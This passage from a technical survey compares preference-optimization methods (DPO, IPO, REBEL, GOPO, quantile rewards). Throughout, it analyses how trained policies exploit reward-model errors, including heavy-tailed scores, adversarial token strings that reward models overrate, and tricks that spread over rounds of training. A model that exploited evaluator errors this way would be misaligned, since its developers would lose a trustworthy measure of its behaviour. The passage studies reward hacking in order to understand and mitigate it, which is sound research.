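The evidence on GOPO comes from a few experiments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a much longer record, and it learns without scores, from stored pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, describe it as a method of choice in small academic projects as well as larger ones such as Llama 3 and OLMo. DPO provides the largest body of evidence about training on order alone, although it trains models rather differently from GOPO.

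### From a KL penalty to a loss on pairs

Like QRPO, DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, so the term with the normalizing constant Z(x) cancels. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one, the preferred response leads by

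Δ = β · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

and the predicted probability of the recorded choice is σ(Δ). Making the recorded choices as probable as possible means minimizing

−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ))

This is the loss for training a reward model, except that the policy's own probabilities now supply the scores.

### A gap with no limit

As with reward models, widening the gap always lowers this loss. An excessive gap in a reward model is only an overconfident score, and a KL penalty can still limit how much it changes the policy. DPO computes the gap from the policy's own probabilities, so widening it changes the policy directly. With β = 0.1, a gap of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the other by about 22,000, and a gap of 2 means a factor of about 485 million.

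When each pair has only one label, nothing in the data limits the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's. Recorded disagreement between labellers would stop that ratio from growing indefinitely. Fisch and colleagues study the single-label case, assuming that the model can set the probability of every response freely and that no response appears in two pairs. They prove that minimizing DPO's loss then drives the ratio to infinity for any positive β, though a larger β can slow its growth.

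In practice, the gap stays finite because networks share parameters between responses and developers stop training early, but the label doesn't determine its size.

### One target for every pair

Identity preference optimization (IPO) gives the gap a finite target. In the form used by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, its loss is

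(Δ − 1)²

Training widens the gap between the two responses when it is below 1 and narrows it when it is above 1. The target gap of 1 is the same whether the better response avoids a dangerous medical error or a spelling mistake, because the label is the same in both cases. Collecting more labels helps only where people disagree. If a share p of people prefers the first response, the best gap is 2p − 1, which is 0.5 for p = 0.75 but 1 for every unanimous choice, regardless of how much the choice matters.

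A single target also causes conflicts between pairs. Suppose response A beats B and B beats C. IPO can satisfy both comparisons with a gap of 1 each, which puts A ahead of C by 2. If the data also show A beating C, IPO also targets a gap of 1 for that pair, and the best compromise reduces A's lead over C from 2 to 1.33. Fisch and colleagues point out that the added evidence reduces confidence in A's lead over C when it should increase it.

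IPO is CDPO with the same stated amount for every pair, so it is the control missing from Whitfill and Slocum's comparison of CDPO with DPO.

### Three ways to put magnitude back

Three methods from 2024 train on pairs of responses and also use the gap between their scores, shown as s in the table. The scores usually come from a reward model.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Gap that minimizes it |
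|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−Δ)) | None |
| IPO | (Δ − 1)² | 1 |
| DPO with an offset | log(1 + exp(α · log s − Δ)) | None |
| Reward-model distillation | (Δ − s)² | s |
| REBEL | (Δₜ − s)² | s, measured from the latest policy |

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) requires the preferred response to lead by more when the gap between the two responses' scores is larger. With the paper's usual setting of α = 1, the loss is log(1 + s · exp(−Δ)), where s is the score gap and Δ is the preferred response's lead under the model being trained. At the start of training, when Δ is 0, the gradient with respect to Δ has size s/(1 + s). That is 0.67 for a score gap of 2 and 0.09 for a gap of 0.1, whereas DPO gives 0.5 for both. As in DPO, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no finite Δ minimizes it.

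Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier for the scores. They trained with many values of β and kept the models that no other model beat on both sentiment and KL divergence. The offset method produced all of these models with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and about two thirds of them with 7,500. In a second test, on reducing toxic language, it produced all of them with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, and 57 per cent with 10,000. With the two smaller datasets in that test, DPO barely lowered toxicity, while the offset method cut it by almost half.

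Those tests gave the offset method an advantage, because it learned from the size of the same scores used to measure success. Summarization was a harder test, because the offsets came from people's ratings on a seven-point scale. In direct comparisons on 100 prompts, the offset method won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of the time at five sampling temperatures. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62 per cent result is clearly above 50 per cent.

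Reward-model distillation (Fisch et al.) trains a reward model on the labelled pairs, then trains the policy so that its gap between the two responses in each pair matches the reward model's. These gaps are finite, and they vary from pair to pair because the reward model generalizes from similar pairs, but they can't contain any information about importance that the labels lacked.

Fisch and colleagues used one reward model as the true judge of summaries, relabelled all the data with it, and selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. Distillation beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most half the time or more than 60 per cent of the time. When the data favoured short summaries, a preference the judge didn't share, matching whichever of five reward models best fitted the policy usually worked even better.

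The comparison with IPO is more informative than the one with DPO because IPO and distillation both use a squared loss on the same pairs and differ mainly in whether the target varies. Variable targets seem to help even when they come from binary labels, but the benefit may be limited to skewed data. On a dataset of helpful responses without an added bias, distillation from one reward model won 65.6 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, and DPO won 64.2 per cent. When compared directly, the two methods each won 48.2 per cent of the time.

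### REBEL and fresh pairs

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, apply a similar loss to new responses. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The policy then learns to match the score gap:

((1/η) · [log(π(y | x)/πₜ(y | x)) − log(π(y′ | x)/πₜ(y′ | x))] − [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])²

Here πₜ is the policy at the start of the round, and η controls how far the round moves it. The next round starts from the new policy. If the fit were perfect, each round would multiply each response's probability by exp(η · r) and then normalize, which is the exact solution for one KL-limited step.

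The most useful comparison in the paper is with iterative DPO, which runs the same loop but records only which response scored higher. The table gives win rates (%) against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Responses | Signal | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored | Which is better | 42.7 | 53.7 |
| Iterative DPO | Fresh | Which is better | 47.2 | 63.1 |
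| PPO | Fresh | Score | 51.7 | 67.4 |
| REBEL | Fresh | Score gap | 55.1 | 70.2 |

Training on fresh instead of stored responses raised the win rate by 4.5 and 9.4 points. Using the score gap as well raised it by another 7.9 and 7.1 points. Both changes seem to matter, since the standard deviation between runs was below 2 points. However, the second change also replaced a loss that has no finite target with one that does. An online version of IPO would have shown how much of the second gain came from the size of the score gap. REBEL's policies also moved slightly further from the reference model than iterative DPO's did.

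The gain was smaller when Gao and colleagues gave DPO and REBEL the same data. They sampled five responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and paired the best with the worst. After one round, REBEL's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 48.3 per cent, against 44.9 for DPO. Without the adjustment, the rates were 41.8 and 41.6. On Arena-Hard, REBEL scored 34.5 and DPO 34.0. Choosing the extremes of five responses tends to remove pairs with tiny reward gaps, so a binary label loses less information. Two further rounds lowered REBEL's Arena-Hard result to 30.0.

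Later comparisons are mixed. CDPO generally did better than DPO in 2025, but in Matrenok and colleagues' tests of QRPO the same year, REBEL beat DPO in only one of five settings, by 0.1 points. Using the size of a gap can evidently help, but whether it does depends on where the gap comes from and how the loss uses it.

### "Slightly better" as a label

Developers sometimes ask labellers to grade how strong a preference is and then throw this information away. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the Llama 3 team recorded four grades of preference but treated the top two as the same and discarded pairs given the other two.

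Liu and colleagues turn each grade into a number z between 0 and 1 and train the reward model to minimize

−z · log σ(δ) − (1 − z) · log σ(−δ)

where δ is the score gap. They suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of people would prefer the response. Such a label works like recorded disagreement and stops the gap from growing without limit. If the grades are right on average, they leave the expected loss unchanged and reduce its random variation. A binary label for a 75 per cent preference would be wrong a quarter of the time.

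The experiments used simulated grades. A 27-billion-parameter reward model estimated the probability that one response was better, and labels with two, three or five levels were drawn at random so that they matched this probability on average. The table gives the RewardBench accuracy, in per cent, of the reward models trained on these labels, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama, 1B | Gemma, 2B |
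|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Better, same or worse | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five grades | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Using five preference grades instead of binary labels added 4.3 and 3.5 points, and most of that gain came from allowing the grade "same". On data similar to the training data, the gain was at most 0.4 points. These figures are probably optimistic, because people's grades are unlikely to be as well calibrated as the simulated ones.

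Afsharrad and colleagues used human grades from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, which have seven levels from much worse to much better. Their framework doesn't assign a percentage to each grade. It learns cut-off points ζ that divide the possible score gaps into intervals, one for each grade, and gives a positive grade k the probability

σ(ζₖ₊₁ − δ) − σ(ζₖ − δ)

The labels thus provide an order of strengths, and training decides how far apart they are.

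The paper's main version made 282 errors on RewardBench, 35 per cent fewer than the 433 made by a reward model trained on binary labels. Its average margin when wrong was 0.5 instead of 3.8, but this difference is hard to interpret because the method limits the size of the cut-offs and therefore the scale of all scores. The results are mixed against older ways of using grades, such as a fixed margin for each grade. In the paper's tables, the main version beat the best of three older methods in seven of twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, each based on one run.

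The exact grades may not matter much. Moving every training label by one level left average accuracy on RewardBench between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from graded information. Its reward model predicts a probability for each of several ratings and uses labels of overall quality as well as comparisons. It was 2.9 to 7.4 per cent more accurate than earlier reward models. All three papers measure the accuracy of reward models, so they don't show how much a policy would improve.

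### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's, compared with the same ratio under the reference model, so training can lower the loss while making both responses less likely. Suppose the reference model gives each response in a pair a probability of 10 per cent. A policy that gives the preferred response 20 per cent and the rejected one 2 per cent has the same loss as a policy that gives them 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The second policy puts the remaining 98.9 per cent of the probability on responses outside the pair.

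Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that has three possible responses and two contradictory labels. One label ranks the first response above the second, and the other ranks the second above the first. The loss is lowest whenever these two responses are equally likely. Splitting all the probability evenly between them and moving nearly all of it to the third response, which neither label covers, can both meet this condition.

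Fisch and colleagues show how training can make the preferred response less probable, even with a single consistent label. They analyse a simple model that chooses words independently of their order. If the two responses share most of their words, training acts mainly on the few that differ. Probability then moves from the preferred response to strings that repeat its most distinctive word. The more similar the two responses are, the faster the preferred one can lose probability.

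Using reward magnitudes doesn't solve this problem by itself. IPO, distillation and REBEL also use only the differences between paired responses, so the 1 and 0.1 per cent in the example would meet their objectives whenever the target ratio is 10. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation finds the best policy if the pairs cover every possible response, which no real dataset does. QRPO avoids the ambiguity by giving each response its own target.

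Preferred responses can become less likely during training without damage to the model. Developers usually train the reference model, π_ref, on these responses before training the policy, π, so the responses resemble the reference model's samples. For such samples, the average of log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative as soon as the policy changes. The preferred responses must therefore become less likely on average. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, quality at first improved as the probability of the preferred responses fell, and declined only after that probability had fallen further.

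### Getting worse without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes when a policy optimizes an imperfect reward model too far. Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

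For each method, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When β allowed a lot of movement, the policy was usually at its best after a quarter of the data and got worse over the remaining three quarters. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve

win rate = d · (a − b · log d)

fitted the results well, as it had for training with a reward model. It peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact formula.

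Among models of the same size, the usual training measures, loss and accuracy at ordering pairs, didn't predict a policy's win rate. Correcting for response length changed the results but didn't stop win rates from declining, so training also exploited weaknesses other than length.

These experiments are strong evidence that discarding magnitudes doesn't prevent over-optimization, because all the methods learned only which response was better. IPO was less prone to over-optimization than DPO and showed little or no decline with the largest model. Since both learned from the same labels, the shape of the loss must explain the difference. A finite target may not be enough, because SLiC did about as badly as DPO even though its loss, max(0, 1 − Δ), also stops widening the gap Δ at 1. Unlike IPO's loss, SLiC's doesn't narrow a gap that training on other pairs has made too wide.

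### From stored pairs to groups of fresh responses

Results from DPO don't transfer directly to online training on ranks. If DPO shifts probability to a response outside its dataset, no label corrects the shift. In GOPO, the policy would soon generate that response, and the reward model would score it. Some of DPO's failures may therefore come from training on stored data rather than from the lack of reward magnitudes, as the gain from DPO to iterative DPO suggests. Offline training does avoid one danger, since the policy can't search for new responses that the evaluator overrates.

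DPO's update on a pair weakens as the pair's gap Δ grows, from a strength of 0.5 at Δ = 0 to 0.02 at Δ = 4. GOPO, by contrast, gives the top response in every group an advantage of 2, however likely the policy has already made that response. Only the KL penalty and the clip limit GOPO's updates, so a GOPO policy could in principle drift in ways that a DPO policy would not.

Experiments on pairs also cannot test what GRPO would lose by using ranks. Two responses have only one reward gap, and its size reflects only the scale of the rewards, which GRPO already discards. REBEL's lead over iterative DPO therefore supports keeping the scale, as Dr. GRPO does, but not preferring GRPO to ranks. Switching GRPO to ranks removes the relative spacing among rewards, which exists only with three or more responses.

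## Whether ranks stop a policy from exploiting evaluator errors

DPO policies over-optimized without receiving reward scores, so discarding score magnitudes can't prevent all exploitation. It may still prevent some, because a bad response that mistakenly gets an enormous score has no more influence than its rank allows. But ranking doesn't correct the error when an evaluator scores a bad response just above the good ones.

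This example adds a bad response, which the evaluator scores highest, to the earlier seven responses scored from 1.0 to 1.6. The table shows the bad response's advantage when its score is far too high and when it is only slightly above the others.

| Score of the bad response | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | Even ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 6.74 | 2.64 | 2.00 |
| 1.7 | 0.35 | 1.53 | 2.00 |

Under ranks, the bad response gains nothing from the exaggerated score. But a narrow lead already earns it the maximum, and no increasing transformation of the scores can change which response comes first. (GRPO's 1.53 and GOPO's 2.00 differ only because GOPO's advantages are larger overall.)

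### Enormous scores for rare responses

A KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from evaluator errors by keeping the policy near the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero.

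Suppose a share 1/t³ of the reference model's responses score above t, and a policy raises that share to 10/t but otherwise leaves the distribution unchanged. For t = 1,000, responses scoring above 1,000 go from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, only one in 100,000 of the policy's responses scores above 1,000,000. The average score still rises by about 15, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. Nearly all responses are the same as before, so if the high scores are errors, average quality has barely changed.

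With a light tail, the same change requires a large KL divergence. If the share of responses scoring above t is e^(−t), raising that share to 10/t produces a KL divergence of about 10 for any large t and adds only about 10 to the average score.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

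To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, which would make them light-tailed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A search for strings that Starling overrates found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. Using that string 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.4 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

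Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they found heavier tails when they trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model with strings of tokens that need not form meaningful text. As the policy moved away from its reference model, the attacked model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. These heavier tails don't satisfy the theorem's condition, which concerns the reference model's own responses, but they show that scores can become extreme during training even if they looked harmless beforehand.

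*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the score distribution separately for each of 500 prompts and found wide variation. But its scores have a maximum, and it calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to that maximum. This is almost the opposite of a tail in which a few responses have enormous scores, so the estimates don't settle the question.

### Stretching scores without changing their order

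An experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes close to a direct test of what ranks would prevent. They made the scores heavy-tailed by replacing each score r with

sign(r) · |r|^κ

for κ = 6, 8 or 10. This transformation makes large scores much larger but preserves their order.

Suppose eight responses have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.6. GRPO gives the top three advantages of 1.53, 1.09 and 0.65. Raising every score to the power κ = 8 changes the top three scores to about 43, 15 and 4, and their advantages to 2.49, 0.49 and −0.26. The update then makes the third-best response less likely instead of more likely. A method that uses only ranks would be unaffected, because the responses keep the same order for any positive κ.

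Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and a KL penalty. The training scores came from a small reward model, and a stronger one served as the gold evaluator. When they stretched the training scores, the training score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference model, but the gold score rose and then collapsed. Adding heavy-tailed random noise instead produced a similar pattern.

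The experiment didn't include a run on ranks. But GOPO would have received the same signal with κ = 10 as with the original scores, so the stretching could not have harmed it. This is good evidence that ranks protect against exaggerated scores, and that GRPO's division by the standard deviation is not enough. It doesn't show whether GOPO would have done well on the original order.

### A cap on how common a response can become

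Quantile rewards, which QRPO uses to measure each response against the reference model's, give a more precise guarantee. With the normalizing constant that Matrenok and colleagues derived, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies a response's reference probability by at most

1 / (β · (1 − exp(−1/β)))

or about ten at β = 0.1. If a trick that fools the evaluator appears in one of every 10,000 reference responses, the best policy uses it at most once in 1,000, however high the evaluator scores it. Raw scores offer no such protection. Suppose the evaluator scores the trick at 10 and everything else at 0. Even with β = 1, the best policy would use the trick 69 per cent of the time.

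Quantile rewards help limit exploitation because they are evenly spread as well as bounded. A reward between 0 and 1 could by itself allow a response to become e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely at β = 0.1. PAR's sigmoid gives a typical early response a reward of 0.5 and an extreme one almost 1, which would allow a factor of up to about e⁵, or 148. Quantiles give a tighter cap because a tenth of the reference model's responses always have quantiles above 0.9. Training raises the probability of those responses too, which leaves less for a response that exploits an evaluator error.

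Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap without any training. The model writes n responses, and an evaluator selects the one with the highest score. No response can become more than n times as likely, and if scores never tie, the KL divergence from the reference model is

log n − (n − 1)/n

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top share of a trusted distribution instead of taking the best option. If the share is one tenth, every response in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely and the rest are never picked. The table compares the three methods at the same cap.

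| Policy | Largest increase in probability | KL divergence | Average quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for quantile rewards, β = 0.1 | 10 times | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Best of 10 | 10 times | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Quantilizer, top tenth | 10 times | 2.30 | 0.95 |

Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers applies to all three. The average harm from the responses, whatever its kind, can be at most ten times the reference model's. This rules out the policies in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which in the earlier example made a type of response ten million times as likely. The KL divergence doesn't rule them out because it averages over all responses, so a huge increase in the probability of a rare response adds little to it.

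Zhang and colleagues address the same weakness by changing the penalty rather than the score. They replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α and penalizes large increases in probability more heavily as α rises. The best policy then multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to

(r − t)^(1/(α − 1))

for scores r above a threshold t, and by zero for scores below it. With α = 2, the factor grows in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. As α grows without limit, the exponent approaches zero, every response above the threshold gets the same factor, and the result is a quantilizer. In the experiments with stretched scores, the gold score usually rose and then levelled off for every order from 2 to 10.

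A tenfold cap gives little protection unless the reference model rarely produces responses that the evaluator overrates. If 5 per cent of its responses have a flaw that leads the evaluator to overrate them, the cap allows that flaw in up to half of the trained policy's responses.

### Ranks in a group that keeps changing

The cap on quantile rewards doesn't apply to GOPO, because GOPO ranks each response against the current policy's responses instead of the reference model's. If a trick becomes ten times as common, the next group of responses already contains it at about that rate, and training can raise the rate again.

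With repeated best-of-8 sampling, a policy can learn to exploit an evaluator error within a few rounds. Suppose one response in 1,000 uses a trick that the evaluator always ranks first. After each round, the model learns to reproduce the responses that best-of-8 selected, and the next round samples from the new model. Over four rounds, the share of responses that use the trick rises from 0.1 per cent to 0.8, 6.2, 40 and then 98 per cent. This has the same effect as applying best-of-4,096 once.

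A KL penalty still holds the policy back, but much less firmly. Let u be the share of the current policy's responses that score below a given response. If the reward is u and the KL penalty has strength β, training comes to rest when

log(π/π_ref) = u/β + constant

This looks like the formula for quantile rewards, but u depends on π. Let s be the response's quantile under the reference model. The ratio π/π_ref is then du/ds, so

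du/ds = C · exp(u/β)

Both u and s run from 0 to 1, which gives C = β · (1 − exp(−1/β)). At the top of the ranking, the ratio is therefore

β · (exp(1/β) − 1)

With β = 0.1, the cap rises from 10 to about 2,200. The top 1 per cent of the reference model's responses would make up 54 per cent of the trained policy's output, compared with 9.5 per cent under a fixed reference.

GOPO's cap is even weaker because its advantages cover a range of 4 instead of 1. A response's expected advantage is 4u − 2 at any group size, so 4/β replaces 1/β in the formula. With β = 0.1, the top response could become about 6 × 10¹⁵ times as likely. The *G3PO* comparison used β = 0.001, which in practice leaves no limit. These calculations ignore the clip and assume that training converges. GRPO also compares responses within the current policy's group, so it doesn't have the fixed cap either.

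GOPO therefore limits how much an exaggerated score can influence one update, but not how common the response can become over many updates.

### When a bad response ranks first

Best-of-n depends only on the order of scores, so it shows what happens when an evaluator's order is wrong at the top. Suppose that a response's quality equals its quantile, except that the top 1 per cent of responses are tricks worth 0. The average quality of the selected response is

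n/(n + 1) · 0.99^(n + 1)

It rises from 0.49 with one response to 0.81 with ten, then falls to 0.51 with 64 and 0.08 with 256. Taking the logarithm of every score, capping the gaps or converting scores to ranks would leave these figures unchanged.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this a winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They argue that average quality changes direction at most once as n grows. This is true if quality rises and then falls along the ranking, as it does here, but not for every pattern of errors.

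The evaluator doesn't need to be biased for this to happen. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The evaluator scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but for responses with a quality between −1 and 1 it adds a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Selecting the top 37 per cent of scores gives an average quality of about 0.74. Selecting the top 1.8 per cent gives only 0.32, because most of those scores belong to mediocre responses with lucky errors. An exact evaluator would have given about 2.5. (Kwa and colleagues say that average quality approaches 0 as selection gets stricter. It actually approaches 1, since the better of the mediocre responses need less luck, but it gets there very slowly.)

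Experiments show the same rise and fall. Hsu and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per question from three language models on school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice science, and used four reward models to select among them. Accuracy first improved as the number of answers grew, but with best-of-n it then typically fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

One way to hedge against evaluator errors is to use the differences between scores. Soft best-of-n selects response i with a probability proportional to exp(λ · rᵢ), so a response that scores slightly higher than another is only slightly more likely to be selected. Khalaf and colleagues tune λ so that selection doesn't become aggressive enough to lower quality. A method based on evenly spaced ranks can also select less aggressively overall, but it can't do so specifically when scores are close.

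### Using score size to decide which signs to trust

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that exploitation often comes from advantages with the wrong sign. Its method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could change.

The last layer of a reward model computes the score as w · h + b, where h is a vector of features that represents the response and w is a vector of learned weights. If h̄ is the group's average feature vector, the smallest change to w that could reverse the sign of advantage Aⱼ has length

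Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

An advantage is fragile if it is small, or if the response has unusual features. SignCert-PO starts from Dr. GRPO's advantages and multiplies each one by

1 − ε/Δⱼ

For example, a response with an advantage of 0.5 and a feature distance of 2 has Δ = 0.25. With ε = 0.1, its advantage falls to 0.3. At the same distance, an advantage of 0.1 has Δ = 0.05 and falls to −0.1. The method therefore weakens some advantages and reverses those with the most fragile signs. The trainer sets ε to reverse a chosen share of each batch, and for the smallest model the best share was 40 per cent.

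Ono and colleagues tested this with a gold evaluator, which was a strong reward model or, for the larger policies, GPT-4.1 Nano. The gold evaluator chose the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a weaker reward model on these choices, then trained the policy on the weaker model's scores. The gold evaluator then compared the policy's responses with reference responses. The table gives win rates in per cent for summaries of Reddit posts and for AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions.

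| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO beat Dr. GRPO in five of the six settings. The largest gain, on Pythia 1B, came from preventing a collapse late in training. Dr. GRPO reached 55.8 per cent there before falling to 21.0, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1. Stopping each run at its peak would have left a gap of only about 6 points, but a developer can't tell from the weaker reward model's score when to stop.

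In another experiment, more relevant to the debate about ranks, Ono and colleagues removed the feature distances and used only the size of the advantage to decide which signs to trust. This version won 54.3 per cent of comparisons on Pythia 1B, so it kept about 85 per cent of the full method's gain over Dr. GRPO. An unreliable reward model can therefore still produce useful magnitudes. A small advantage suggests that its sign may be wrong, even if a large one doesn't show exactly how good the response is.

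Using ranks discards part of this warning. Responses in the middle of a group still get smaller advantages, but a group of near-ties has as much influence as any other group, as in GRPO. The version based on size alone would weaken or reverse the advantages in such a group. Ono and colleagues didn't test ranks, so how much this would hurt GOPO is unknown.

The reward model's ordering also got worse during training. On Pythia 1B under Dr. GRPO, it matched the gold evaluator's ordering on an average of 52.9 per cent of pairs of the policy's own responses over the run, little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. With SignCert-PO and a reversal share of 40 per cent, the average was 62.8 per cent, apparently because the policy kept producing responses that the reward model could still rank.

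Weighting by reliability doesn't replace a KL penalty, because the gold score collapsed under both Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO when the penalty was 0.001. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, BSPO, which keeps the policy near responses that the earlier policy supported, won 78.3 per cent, far more than either Dr. GRPO or SignCert-PO. When the Pythia reward model had learned from about 20 comparisons per prompt, Dr. GRPO won 64.1 per cent and SignCert-PO won no more than 56.1 per cent at any reversal share. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings using the gold evaluator's verdicts, which developers don't have in practice.

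Ono and colleagues point out that one very large error can shift the group's mean and change the signs of the other responses' advantages, as the mistaken 9.0 did in the earlier group of eight. Ranks largely prevent these sign changes, which SignCert-PO isn't designed to correct. Ranks and reliability weights therefore address different errors, and a method could combine them by ranking responses and using the original scores to set how strongly each group affects the policy.

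### Win rates as rewards for images

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) compares all pairs of images in a group to reduce reward hacking in image generation. Each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, and GRPO then standardizes these win rates as usual. The paper attributes reward hacking to GRPO's division, which magnifies tiny differences between scores. *ArenaRL* describes the same problem for text.

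The paper argues that win rates help because they spread the rewards across the range from 0 to 1, but the wider spread can't help by itself because GRPO scales each group's rewards to a standard deviation of 1. If eight images are equally good and the preference model picks winners at random, their win rates typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 when the order is clear and consistent. After scaling, the random verdicts have as much influence as the reliable ones.

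Any benefit must therefore come from more accurate judgments. Each win rate averages seven comparisons, which reduces random errors, and judging images side by side may improve accuracy as it did for translations. Neither helps if the preference model consistently favours a flaw such as oversaturated colour.

### How much improvement a reward model can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 experiments with explicit reward models are still the basis for measuring over-optimization. With d again for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

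d · (a − b · d)

which rises at first, peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. Reinforcement learning followed the curve that later fitted DPO as well. Since best-of-n uses only the order of scores, the formula above describes over-optimization on ranks as well as on scores.

Those experiments didn't establish a simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The training data contain M comparisons, the policy's KL divergence is at most K, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The average improvement over the reference model is then at most

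σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The policy can't gain much from moving further than the data support, or from having more data if it isn't allowed to move. With suitable comparisons, a policy can achieve this rate of growth, but with a smaller constant.

The limit applies however the policy uses the comparisons, so converting scores to ranks can't raise it. It is the same for error-free comparisons, which show only order, and for comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors, whose frequency also gives information about the size of reward gaps. Under these assumptions, knowing magnitudes doesn't change how fast the achievable improvement grows. But the model assumes that all comparisons are of independent responses with normally distributed rewards, so it leaves out rare disasters and trade-offs between prompts, where magnitudes matter most.

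Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M of its choices, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, then used them to select from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, and a fit in log M explained 99.0 per cent. Fits in √M and M explained only 80 and 57 per cent. The results are therefore stronger evidence of very slow growth than of the exact formula. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), raising M from 600 to 300,000 would have increased it by only 40 per cent.

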